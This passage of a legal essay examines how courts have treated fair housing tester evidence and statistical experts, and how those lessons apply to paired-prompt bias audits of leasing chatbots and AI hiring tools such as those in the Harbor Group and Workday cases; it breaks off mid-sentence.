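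More tests don't guarantee a stronger case. In *Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi* (1990), 28 tester couples, some Black and some White, visited a real-estate agency outside Chicago. Its agents mainly showed the Black couples homes in Bellwood, which was 45% Black, and the White couples homes in nearby White suburbs. The Seventh Circuit said this evidence "supported but did not compel" an inference of steering. The agents might have been following their customers' wishes. They also might have handled White visitors differently out of inexperience, since more than 90% of their customers were Black. The court ordered a new trial for most of the defendants because the trial judge had told jurors they could find a violation without finding intent.

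The court threw out the case against one agent. A Black couple had testified that he kept taking the listings book from them and turning it back to the Bellwood pages. No White couple had dealt with him, so the jury could not tell whether he did this to everyone.

### Judging tests one at a time

The most detailed example of a factfinder weighing test results is *Heights Community Congress v. Hilltop Realty* (1983), a federal trial court case in Ohio. A community group and the city of Cleveland Heights accused the firm of steering buyers by race. The judge called the HUD-style testing method "generally valid", excluded a consultant's 70-page report on one round of tests, and then examined eleven pairs individually. For each, he worked out what the testers had asked for, what the agents had shown them, and whose account to believe.

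The judge found violations that counted toward the claim in five of the eleven pairs. In one, an agent told the White testers that they were lucky to be White because they could get a better deal, and suggested that the Black tester consider a home in a predominantly Black area she had not asked about. In a sixth pair the judge found steering, but the plaintiffs could not rely on it because it was not into or away from Cleveland Heights. He found no violation in the other five. Including two incidents with real buyers, he found eight violations, though an appeals court later reversed part of his decision.

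Several pairs failed because of problems that a careful investigator could have prevented. One Black tester mentioned that her husband had a new job at a General Electric plant, so the agent showed her homes near it. Her White counterpart said that she wanted to live near her mother, and saw homes only in her mother's suburb. Both had departed from their instructions, and the judge accepted the agent's explanation for the difference. He also drew no inference from the fact that Black testers in three pairs had faced more questions about money. In each of those pairs, the two testers had dealt with different agents, and agents varied in how they questioned customers.

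One pair failed because the plaintiffs could not show that the agent knew the tester's race. In August 1976 Edward Kuzma, who was White, went to an open house with his wife, and the agent later showed them four homes. Hattie Spagnolo, who was Black, was instructed to go to the open house but telephoned instead. After she postponed her appointment, someone from the office called to say that the agent was out. She phoned straight back in what she described as "a white tone of voice" and learned that he was in. He then told her that she probably could not see the house, and later that the seller's child was ill.

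The judge never decided whether this was steering. Spagnolo had not told the agent that she was Black, and nothing in her account of the calls showed that he knew. Without that knowledge, he could not have treated her worse because of her race. By contrast, in a later Illinois case described by the National Association of Realtors, the landlord asked callers about their race, so he clearly had race in mind.

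Under *Dwivedi*, a plaintiff may not fill this gap by inferring what agents believed about a tester's race from how they treated him. The plaintiffs had counted Mr. Gomez, a White Hispanic tester, as Black for the purposes of the lawsuit, assuming the agents must have thought he was Black because they showed him homes in Bellwood. The Seventh Circuit called that assumption circular and said the agents' belief was a question for the jury.

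Under this rule, an investigator testing a chatbot must show that the cue reached the system that wrote the reply. If the company's software removes names before passing a message to the language model, the surname cannot have caused the model to treat Peterson and Lopez differently. The investigator also cannot use the chatbot's worse treatment of Lopez as proof that it identified her as Hispanic. Stating the ethnicity in the message would remove most of the doubt, but few renters state theirs.

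### Saved exchanges as evidence

Much of the *Hilltop* trial concerned who had said what several years earlier, and the judge often preferred a tester's same-day report to an agent's recollection. A saved exchange with a company's own chatbot records the deployed system's responses, which settles most disputes of this kind.

Someone must authenticate a transcript before a court can admit it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what its proponent claims. The investigator's testimony that she typed the messages and saved the replies should usually be enough. But anyone can edit a screenshot, so it is safer for her to save the whole page with its web address, date and time, and to ask the company early on to preserve its logs, which can confirm or contradict her copy. The rule against hearsay should not exclude the chatbot's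 reply, because it covers out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, and she is offering the reply only to prove that the chatbot gave it.

Completeness is harder to establish. Under Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a record, the other side can insist on adding any other part that in fairness belongs with it. In *Hilltop*, one tester lost the printout of homes her agent had given her, so the judge could not check the agent's claim that the ones she liked had sold. Another wrote down only three of the homes her agent suggested and could not recall where the others were. Some testers also turned down offers to see more homes, which weakened the inference that the agents had limited their choices.

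A chatbot test can go wrong in the same ways. An investigator who closes the window after the first reply will not know whether Lopez would have received a list of viewing times by email an hour later. The transcript may also omit things that shaped the reply, such as earlier messages from the same account, the user's location, or the apartments listed at that minute. She should use fresh sessions, send the two messages close together, continue both conversations until they finish, and record which apartments were listed.

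An investigator might also show the court only the most striking pairs. A housing test takes two people and much of a day, which limits how many anyone can run and discard, but a chatbot test takes a minute. Suppose that a chatbot fails to offer a viewing one time in ten, at random, whatever the customer's name. Of 50 Peterson–Lopez pairs, about nine will differ, roughly half of them in Peterson's favor. The chance that at least one pair favors him is 99%. If the investigator brings only that pair to court, the transcript will be authentic but will not be evidence of discrimination.

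Defendants can check whether the investigator discarded any test pairs. Parties can obtain testing protocols through discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, if the protocols relate to the facts of the case (University of Iowa Legal Clinic, 2020). Defense counsel can also ask the investigator under oath how many pairs she sent. Her answer is much more credible if she logged every run, including those that showed no difference.

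### When one pair shows only chance

Even if an investigator sent only one pair and disclosed everything, the difference between the replies may be due to chance. A language model usually picks each word or part of a word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same message can get different answers. In the example above, about 18% of pairs will differ by chance. Jurors who see only the two transcripts can't tell this chatbot from one that turns away everyone named Lopez.

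Human agents vary too, as the three-person tests in Baltimore and Miami showed. But jurors know something about how people behave, and in the housing cases they usually had other evidence. When the agent told the Johnsons that nothing was available, vacancy records showed that this was false, and a rental agent paid partly by commission has little innocent reason to turn away customers. A false answer from a chatbot is weaker evidence of discrimination, because language models make false statements without any motive. Proof that apartments were available would establish the error but reveal little about its cause.

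Supporters of the eyewitness view reply, with good reason, that repeating a test can expose the problem and requires no new rule of evidence. The Milwaukee council ran repeat tests after its first one. Suppose the investigator sends each message 20 more times. A chatbot that errs at random will fail to offer Peterson and Lopez a viewing about twice each. If it instead fails to offer Lopez a viewing 19 times and Peterson once, jurors can understand the result without a statistician.

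Cross-examination can also give the jury a reason to discount an investigator's pair, such as her admission that she never sent the same message twice. The company can rerun its own chatbot and search its logs for other customers. Once the burden of production shifts to the company, it cannot simply assert that its software is unpredictable.

These safeguards work best at trial, though, and most complaints never get that far. A landlord who licenses a chatbot from a vendor may have no logs and may settle before anyone repeats the test. The vendor may also have replaced the model by then, which would make the test impossible to repeat. The investigator should therefore repeat the test herself, on the same day, before she accuses anyone.

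Repeating the test also makes experts necessary again. If the chatbot turns away Lopez six times in 20 and Peterson twice in 20, jurors cannot tell without statistics whether chance explains the gap. The investigator may report the counts, but only a qualified expert may testify that they rule out chance.

Plaintiffs who rely on large comparisons already accept this. When fair housing groups sued Bank of America over its upkeep of foreclosed homes, they relied on an investigation of properties in 37 cities and a statistically significant racial disparity. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion*, they offered at least four expert witnesses on the investigation's validity. An audit of thousands of prompt pairs is more like that investigation than like the Johnsons' half hour at the Mansards.

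## The view that tests must meet research standards

A fair housing group that relies on a rate instead of a conversation needs someone to vouch for the method behind the rate. On this view, the method should meet research standards. The investigator should set a protocol, follow it, and analyze the results in a way that suits the data. If the investigator fails to do so, a court should disregard the audit. The main precedent comes from the St. Louis steering case in which the Justice Department filed its brief. In February 2001 the judge barred the fair housing group's experts from interpreting its tests, but six days later he let the testers testify.

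### How the St. Louis tests went wrong

In 1996 officials in Florissant, a suburb of St. Louis, suspected that real-estate agents were steering buyers by race. Their only tangible evidence was an anonymous phone call. The city hired the Metropolitan St. Louis Equal Housing Opportunity Council to test several agencies. The council concluded that all but the one Black-owned agency were steering. It ran follow-up tests in 1997, reached the same conclusion about two Gundaker offices, and sued together with the city.

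Judge Limbaugh, in *Met. St. Louis Equal Housing Opportunity Council v. Gundaker Real Estate Co* (2001), found that the tests were "seriously flawed and lacked any reasonable indicia of reliability." He did not question the testers' honesty. His objections were to how the council had designed and run the tests:

- **Instructions.** Some forms told testers to ask about the "City of Florissant" and others about the "Florissant area." An agent who hears the second request has more reason to suggest homes outside the city, which could look like steering.
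- **Scripts.** Several testers changed their personal background, their reason for contacting the agent, or the type of house they wanted.
- **Forms.** Some testers left parts blank. Couples who had made a visit together sometimes recorded different numbers of homes.
- **Debriefing.** In 1996 the coordinator filled out a debriefing form, usually within about 48 hours. His successor in 1997 sometimes debriefed testers by telephone or without their forms in front of her, and she never debriefed at least one of them.

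At the Gundaker offices, the White and Black testers had also approached different agents. At the Black-owned agency, which the council cleared, every tester met the owner. This was the only agency where both testers dealt with the same person, so ordinary differences between agents may explain some of what the council judged to be steering elsewhere.

The council replied that research standards did not apply because it had run enforcement tests. Limbaugh rejected this argument, partly because no home seeker had complained and the council's own reports called the work a "study." The council also could not say what standards applied to enforcement tests. One of its witnesses, Clifford Schrupp, had used testers since the 1960s. He offered three rules he had learned from talking to fair housing lawyers: test someone covered by the Fair Housing Act, keep the testers and their papers available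 for court, and gather evidence that bears on a violation. Following these rules would not necessarily reveal whether a tester had changed the script.

Limbaugh went too far in treating the two kinds of testing as the same technique. Enforcement investigators have good reasons to retest and change a test as they go, as the Milwaukee council did when a landlord kept missing appointments. But an investigator who adapts a test can still write down each change and the reason for it. The St. Louis council had ignored HUD's protocol and had no protocol of its own.

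### Testers may testify, but experts may not

The council's statistical expert, an urban geographer named William Peterman, ran three statistical tests on the council's data and concluded that Gundaker had steered buyers by race. He conceded that the first, a t-test, was the wrong one, which he had learned from another expert's article. The second was a chi-square test, which in its usual form treats every visit as independent, although matched testers come in pairs. The council's lawyers defended it by arguing that the data were not matched pairs, but both of the council's published reports had called them that. Peterman admitted that the third, a test from geography that measures the distances between points on a map, could not show steering.

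Peterman had also never looked at the testers' forms. The council's staff had condensed the forms into a data set and told him that they had collected the data properly. When the defense's statistician, Mike Tiktinsky, compared the forms with the data set, he found that they often disagreed about how many homes the testers had seen. Tiktinsky also could not find a consistent rule for which tests Peterman's analysis left out. It omitted a test in which a couple had not completed the form, but included one in which the tester had filled it out two years late.

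Limbaugh barred Peterman, Schrupp and a third witness, Shanna Smith of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), from testifying that the tests were reliable or that the data showed steering. He allowed Tiktinsky and another defense expert to describe the tests' flaws, so the jury would hear expert testimony about the tests only from the defense. But he said that social-science methods, "if adhered to closely, might satisfy" the rule on expert testimony.

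Smith also wanted to testify that people can identify a speaker's race over the telephone. Limbaugh excluded this as well, because Smith had no training in linguistics, had never heard the testers' conversations, and did not know the region's accents. An auditor who testifies that a model treats "Isabella Lopez" as a Hispanic name makes a similar claim and should have evidence about that name and that model.

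Gundaker then asked Judge Limbaugh to exclude the tests themselves and end the case, since the council now had no expert to interpret them. He refused in *Metro. St. Louis Equal Hous. Opportunity Council v. Gundaker Real Estate Co* (2001), writing that tester evidence is "factual evidence" and that its flaws affect its weight. The testers could describe their visits and explain how they filled out the forms, the agents could give their side, and the lawyers could cross-examine everyone about the inconsistencies. He thought a reasonable juror could find that one or more agents had steered buyers, or that none had.

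Under these two rulings, the same data can be admissible as testimony but inadmissible as the basis for an expert's inference. This distinction is sensible because jurors can judge whether a tester remembers a meeting with an agent, but they cannot easily judge a statistical result calculated from a faulty summary.

The split would do more damage to a prompt audit than it did to the St. Louis council. Suppose an auditor sends a leasing chatbot 5,000 pairs of messages, and the chatbot fails to offer a viewing to Lopez 9% of the time and to Peterson 7% of the time. No juror will read 10,000 replies, and no single pair can show a gap of two percentage points. If the judge excludes the statistician, the auditor can still testify about individual exchanges, but the jury will not learn whether chance could explain the gap.

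### Later rulings on foreclosed homes

Courts have since been more receptive to fair housing groups' experts. After the 2008 financial crisis, NFHA and local groups inspected foreclosed homes that banks owned. They counted visible defects, such as uncut grass and broken windows, and compared mostly White neighborhoods with mostly non-White ones. They used no testers or matched pairs. In 2016, HUD rejected a complaint against U.S. Bank based on the same method, noting that nobody can move a house to another neighborhood to see how the bank treats it there. The groups therefore had to adjust for other differences statistically, whereas a prompt auditor can hold the text constant and change only the cue. The rulings are a better guide to how judges treat data collection and analysis than to what a matched pair can prove.

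The Bank of America case covered 1,405 homes. Those in non-White areas had an average of 3.06 more defects. The groups' sociologist, Jacob Rugh, found that 20 other variables explained 39% of the gap, and he attributed the remaining 61% to race. The bank objected that the data were too flawed and the list of variables too short. In *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Bank of America* (2023), Judge Stephanie Gallagher of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland admitted Rugh's testimony, holding that these objections concerned its weight.

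Gallagher also let Pamela Kisch, the director of a Michigan fair housing center, explain why enforcement would suffer if tests had to meet scientific standards. Limbaugh had excluded a similar kind of opinion. Kisch could not tell jurors what the Fair Housing Act requires, but she could compare the investigation with tests that had succeeded in other cases.

The ruling also allowed some data analysis as lay testimony. Lindsay Augustine, an NFHA official, had used Excel to select the homes for which a contractor accepted responsibility and to compare the defects in White and non-White areas. Gallagher admitted her analysis because she knew the data from her job and the arithmetic was simple. By the same reasoning, an auditor could probably report the 9% and 7% figures without testifying as an expert.

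Six weeks later, Gallagher denied the defendants' motions for summary judgment in the second *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Bank of America* opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. The defendants relied on HUD's criticism that a single visit cannot show whether a house is getting better or worse, since a run-down house may be improving under the bank's care. Rugh answered that if the bank had been repairing damage left by earlier owners, the homes it had owned longer should have had fewer defects, and they did not. Gallagher left the dispute to a jury, so a method that HUD had called fatally flawed survived summary judgment with a regression added.

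A federal judge in Illinois, Manish Shah, in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Deutsche Bank National Trust* (2025), also admitted the groups' main statistical evidence, an analysis by the Yale economist Ian Ayres that started from 1,276 inspected homes and controlled for 85 variables other than race. The parties argued mostly about edits to the data. NFHA's staff had corrected the local inspectors' scores by checking them against photographs, and had then destroyed the handwritten forms. The defense's expert found 267 homes for which the forms survived. The edits had affected White and non-White neighborhoods unevenly, and when he reran the analysis with the original scores, the statistically significant racial gap disappeared. Ayres replied with a separate analysis of 256 homes whose database entries showed no later edits, and still found the gap. Shah held that a jury should decide which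 data to believe.

Shah was stricter about work that the groups' experts had added later. Ayres had asked two people who did not know the racial makeup of the neighborhoods to score photographs of the homes. Shah excluded the results because the analysis used none of the 85 controls. Another expert, Deavay Tyler, had received a list of the defects that inspectors had marked and searched the photographs of each home until he found one that confirmed each defect. Shah excluded that review partly because Tyler had worked backward from the inspectors' list. Shah also struck more than 50 pages of new calculations that Ayres had produced after the deadline for expert reports.

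These outcomes differ from Limbaugh's partly because of preparation. NFHA had a standard checklist, trained inspectors and well-qualified statisticians. It had also kept the photographs, so anyone who doubted a score could check it against them. Limbaugh faulted Peterman for trusting a summary he had not checked, while in the Illinois case Shah allowed Ayres to rely on data that other people had collected and edited.

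### Rule 702 since 2023

Gallagher decided the Bank of America case under an older version of Rule 702. An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023, added the "more likely than not" burden to the rule's text. It also replaced the requirement that the expert "has reliably applied" sound methods with a requirement that the opinion itself reflect a reliable application of them. This second change is aimed at experts who use a good method and then claim more than it supports. For example, an auditor might find that a model favors Peterson over Lopez and then testify that it is biased against Hispanic renters in general.

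Limbaugh had already required the council to prove reliability by a preponderance of the evidence, so the amendment would have changed little in his courtroom. The Bank of America ruling is more vulnerable because Gallagher acknowledged the defendants' "forceful objections" to the investigation's methods but treated them as questions of weight. A judge applying the amended rule might examine those objections more closely before admitting the testimony.

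The Deutsche Bank ruling, issued 16 months after the amendment, suggests that the amendment's effect may be modest, since Shah still left disputes about data quality to the jury. But he excluded the photograph analysis for omitting variables, a flaw that he said usually affects only the weight of an analysis. These decisions by individual trial judges don't bind other courts, so an auditor can't count on a lenient judge.

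### Whether proposed Rule 707 would cover an audit

An auditor might also offer a machine's analysis without an expert. Suppose a second language model reads the chatbot's 10,000 replies and scores each one for how welcoming it is. If a human analyst gave those scores as expert opinion, Rule 702 would apply. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) explains that the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by offering machine output directly.

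According to the text printed by Law360, the rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence "without an expert witness" and the evidence "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness." The court could then admit it only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempts the output of basic scientific instruments.

The chatbot's replies to Peterson and Lopez would probably fall outside the rule. The auditor offers them to show how the chatbot treated two customers, and a human leasing agent who wrote the same words would not be giving an expert opinion. The rule would probably apply to the second model's scores if the auditor offered them without an expert, although a simple label such as "offers a viewing" might be exempt because any reader could supply it. If an expert presented the scores, Rule 702 would already apply and the new rule would add nothing. The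 new rule could also apply to a defendant's evidence, for example if a landlord offered a screening program's risk score as proof that an applicant was likely to miss the rent.

The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the comment period ended in February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Some critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested that the rule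 cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of all machine-generated evidence. That wording would make it clearer that the rule does not apply to a chatbot's reply to a renter.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the draft, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. An auditor who wants to use a model's scores should therefore prepare for Rule 702 by having an expert compare a sample of them with human readers' scores.

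### The same failures in a prompt audit

Most of the problems in these cases could also occur in a prompt audit, and good records would prevent or expose them.

| What went wrong | How it could happen in a prompt audit | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Testers changed their stories or asked about different areas | The wording differs within a pair, or the investigator improvises a follow-up question | A frozen script with the exact text of every message and a rule for each follow-up |
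| White and Black testers met different agents | The vendor updates the model between the two messages, or the settings differ | The model version, settings and time of every request |
| Testers left forms incomplete | The auditor's software saves only the replies that it can classify | A complete log that includes errors, refusals and cut-off replies |
| The statistician's analysis left out some flawed tests and included others | The auditor discards odd replies after seeing which name they favor | Exclusion rules written before the first run, and a count of the pairs that each rule removed |
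| The statistician never saw the forms | The statistician sees only a spreadsheet of labels | The raw replies, linked to their labels |
| Staff edited scores and destroyed the originals | The auditor relabels replies and overwrites the old labels | Every version of each label, with the date and reason for the change |
| An expert looked for photographs that confirmed known defects | The person who labels the replies knows which name received each one | Copies of the replies with the names removed |

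Exclusions need particular care because a few of them can create a disparity. Suppose an audit produces 80 discordant pairs, 40 favoring Peterson and 40 favoring Lopez. The auditor then reads the replies and discards 20 of the pairs that favor Lopez because the chatbot misunderstood the question. The remaining split is 40 to 20, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 74 tries. Each exclusion may seem reasonable on its own, but the auditor has not looked for the same misunderstanding in the pairs that favor Peterson. An exclusion rule written in advance would apply to both sets of pairs.

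Pooling is another risk. Shah discussed an earlier lending case against Wells Fargo in which the expert had combined the bank's own loans with loans it had bought from other lenders. The court excluded the analysis because it could not isolate the bank's own decisions. An audit has the same defect if it averages replies from four companies' models when the lawsuit is about only one of them, or if it combines replies from before and after a major update.

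When someone labels the replies may matter too. In the Deutsche Bank case, the photographs were not hearsay, but the inspectors' scores were, because a score is a person's statement about what they saw. Shah accepted most of the scores under the hearsay exception for business records, since NFHA's staff had routinely reviewed them soon after the inspections. He excluded the records of 45 homes that the staff had reviewed after NFHA sued. The labels a person gives a chatbot's replies are like the scores, while the saved replies themselves are like the photographs. An auditor should therefore finish the labeling promptly and before suing, or be ready to have the labeler testify.

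The other side should also be able to check the raw data. NFHA's staff threw away the handwritten forms because they thought the forms were redundant once the scores were in the database. The judges in both cases found no bad faith, but as a sanction they allowed each side to present evidence and argument about the missing forms at trial. In the Bank of America case, more than 30,000 photographs made the loss of the forms less harmful. A prompt auditor has less excuse for missing raw data, since 10,000 replies fit in a small file.

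Openness carries a risk, because a company that sees the prompts early could adjust its chatbot to pass only those prompts. The auditor can avoid this by giving a dated copy of the protocol to a lawyer before the first run and disclosing the prompts after testing ends.

### What small organizations can afford

The main objection to research standards is that the groups that do most of the testing can't afford to meet them. Kisch made this argument in the Bank of America case, and the fair housing groups there said that HUD's demands for comparable homes were impossible to meet. The objection is serious, because a research institute supported HUD's national studies, while the St. Louis council depended mainly on a federal grant program. If only well-funded organizations can produce usable evidence, many landlords will never be tested.

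Gallagher's legal reply was to reject the suggestion that "practical obstacles" relax the burden of proof. A false finding does the same harm to a landlord who did not discriminate, whatever the accuser's budget. In practice, many of the St. Louis failures also had little to do with money. Printing the same target area on every form, for example, costs nothing. Good records are even easier to keep in a prompt audit, because a short program can send identical messages, save every reply and record the time.

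The expert is the largest remaining expense. Groups can reduce it by sharing a protocol and the software that runs it, as the twenty organizations in the Deutsche Bank case shared NFHA's checklist and database. They can also wait to hire an expert until they need to prove a rate. The St. Louis council kept its case going with only testers, although it would have had no experts of its own to answer the defense's.

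A group that tests a landlord's chatbot through the public website usually cannot see the model version or the settings. It would be unfair to exclude its results for lacking information that only the landlord or the vendor has. The group should save each exchange, ask the landlord to preserve the logs, and alternate the order of the names so that an unannounced update affects both names about equally.

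## The view that only tests of the system in use count

On this view, an audit counts only if it tests the deployed system, because the law applies to what a landlord, lender or employer did. Suppose a fair housing group opens an account with the company whose language model runs a landlord's leasing chatbot, writes its own prompts, and finds that the model offers Peterson a viewing more often than Lopez. The landlord never used the model that way, so the group may have tested the wrong thing even if its records are perfect. The chatbot's instructions may require it to offer every customer the same times, other software may remove names before the model receives the message, and a leasing agent may take over before anyone books a visit.

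A researcher's prompt to a general-purpose model is neither a landlord's treatment of a customer nor a landlord's policy, so on its own it fits neither legal theory. The results can also mislead, because a landlord's instructions may suppress a bias the model has or add one it lacks.

### Four tests that missed the problem

Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, ran four experiments in which a common kind of bias test misrepresented how a system would behave in use. The first most resembles a paired-prompt audit. The researchers generated 250 fictitious résumés for a social-work job and made four versions of each, with a White, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name. Five small language models summarized the résumés. Another model, acting as the hiring manager, read each summary and decided whether to offer an interview.

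A conventional check would compare the quality of the summaries across groups. The researchers did this with ROUGE, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. Each of the five models scored about equally well for every group, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a company might reasonably have chosen it. But with that model's summaries, the simulated manager interviewed White candidates at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates. With Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap between groups was under 2%.

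One pair, from a third model, shows why the score didn't reveal the problem. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" matched the reference better than the one for "John Harris" (0.42 against 0.33), but it was about a quarter shorter and less positive, and only Harris got the interview. The researchers also had Llama-2-7B summarize the résumés without names and added the names afterward. The manager's decisions became much less biased, which suggests that most of the problem lay in the summaries. The experiment shows that an auditor can measure the wrong output. It doesn't estimate bias in real hiring, because no human made any of the decisions and a 5% gap is at most about a dozen résumés in 250.

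The second experiment concerned red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Seven models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions about women, and the researchers put these to four chatbots. Llama3-8B gave the most offensive answers overall, but it appeared to be the least biased of the four when Mistral-7B wrote the questions. A company that used only Mistral-7B as its tester would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Llama3-8B.

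In the third experiment, the researchers placed similar questions about gay people after zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health. Gemma-2-2B did worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the hostile question came first, but better when it came after a conversation. The fourth experiment varied a user-adjustable setting on an image generator. At the lowest value, pictures of White, Black, Asian and Latina women received similar scores for sexualized content. From the middle of the range upward, pictures of Latina women scored far higher than the others.

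Three of these experiments measured offensive or sexualized output rather than decisions about homes or jobs, and none used a commercial product. They are good evidence that a result can change with the prompt writer, the conversation and the settings, but they don't show how often it changes in practice. In a 2024 memo that the Trump administration has since replaced, the White House budget office told federal agencies that test conditions should "mirror as closely as possible" those of deployment. Zollo and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have good enough methods to do this.

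A later NFHA project comes somewhat closer to real use. *Assessing Sources of Bias*, by Samad, Lam and colleagues, asked models to write descriptions of 800 property listings from four cities, as a real-estate agent might. The first prompt was bare, and later ones added the zip code, the surroundings and finally the buyer's race. Subtracting each result from the next isolates the effect of one addition. In the early results, the descriptions were highly positive under every condition, and their tone barely changed across prompts. The same method could isolate the effect of a landlord's instructions, but the project has tested only models and prompts, not a company's live product.

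### A leasing chatbot that refused vouchers

The best argument for testing live systems comes from a lawsuit in which the underlying model may have played no part in the problem. Elizabeth Richardson, who is Black, wanted to rent at Northgate Crossing Apartments in Wheeling, Illinois, with a federal housing voucher, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023). The AI leasing agent on the management company's website told her it would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a fair housing group in the Chicago suburbs.

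The group then spent more than six months investigating. Open Communities (2024) reported that it examined the chatbot's statements about vouchers at over 100 properties that Harbor Group managed and found the same blanket refusal in several states. On September 25, 2023, the group and Richardson sued Harbor Group and PERQ, the chatbot's supplier, in federal court.

The Fair Housing Act does not list voucher holders as a protected group, so the plaintiffs relied on disparate impact. Black renters make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, according to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023). A paired test of race would have found nothing, because the chatbot would have refused both Peterson and Lopez if both had vouchers. An audit of a language model would probably have found nothing either.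 Open Communities described the chatbot as "preprogrammed" to detect and reject voucher holders, which only someone who used the product or read its instructions could have discovered.

The case settled in January 2024. Harbor Group agreed not to deny applicants solely because of their source of income, and to report voucher applications and denials in eight states for two years. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* adds that PERQ promised not to supply any client with a chatbot that broke the Act by automatically denying voucher holders. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing. No judge ruled on the group's evidence, so although the case shows how to investigate a chatbot, it sets no standard for the evidence a court will accept.

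The legal theory is also less secure than the transcripts. Mahon Scoles (2026) explains in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can challenge a policy when the disparity comes from existing demographic patterns. A claim that a voucher ban falls mainly on Black renters depends on such a pattern, so a court in some parts of the country could dismiss the claim however well the group had documented the chatbot's answers.

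### A hiring vendor with thousands of customers

Anyone could talk to Harbor Group's chatbot, but applicants rarely see the software that ranks their résumés. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools unlawfully rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday, which supplies the hiring software, rather than the employers.

Workday answered that it was not an employer. On July 12, 2024, a federal court in California held that a vendor can be liable as its customers' agent, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Labor and Employment Law Insights' *California Court Finds That HR Vendors Using Artificial Intelligence Can Be Liable* (2024) reports that the court dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. In June 2026,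 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this law makes Workday directly liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, so the claim doesn't depend on a customer's liability.

The plaintiffs' early evidence was their own experience. Four others over forty joined Mobley, and they allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the opinion in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A long run of rejections is reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether the software, a recruiter or a strong field of applicants was responsible, and there is no matched applicant to compare the plaintiffs with.

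In May 2025 the court nevertheless let the age claim proceed, for the time being, as a collective action that other applicants could join. Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that the court rejected this argument because the plaintiffs had alleged a "unified policy" of using the tools to score, sort, rank or screen people. Their shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms.

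More than 15,000 people have since joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. Both requests were still pending in mid-November.

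Workday is thus making the deployed-system argument in its own defense. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and if each configuration is a separate system, plaintiffs might need thousands of separate tests. The argument is sound where a customer's settings change who gets an interview, but weaker where customers share a component that scores applicants identically for all of them. A court can't tell which is true from the number of customers alone, so someone has to run the same applications through several configurations and compare the results.

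### How an outsider can reach a deployed system

Posing as a customer is the most direct method, because the reply reflects every instruction and filter in the product. The investigator learns what happened to a customer, but rarely why, and can't see anything that happens outside the conversation. If the chatbot passes Lopez's details to a screening program, for example, the investigator won't see her score.

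Hiring tools are much harder to test covertly. An investigator can send an employer two matched applications, but the employer's response depends on both the software's ranking and a recruiter's judgment, and she may not know whether the ranking was switched on. The two applications may also compete with each other for the same interview. Many websites also forbid fictitious profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for bias, a federal judge concluded that violating a site's terms of service was not in itself a federal computer crime. A site can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

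Covert testing also needs staff, and the groups that do it have lost funding. NFHA and a Tennessee group sued HUD in June 2025 for withholding more than $20 million in fair housing grants. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Department of Housing and Urban Development*, HUD committed the 2024 money that September, after a court order, and the case is ongoing.

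Discovery can give a plaintiff more access to the system than covert use does. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" material that the other side controls. An expert might therefore obtain the chatbot's instructions, its logs and a working copy on which to run matched pairs. Mahon Scoles argues that these rules have handled AI well and that fears about secret algorithms are overstated. She thinks the harder task is gathering enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, which a plaintiff must do before discovery can help.

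The Workday case supports her second point better than her first. In May 2026 the magistrate judge refused to order production of the two sets of data that bore most directly on bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain why:

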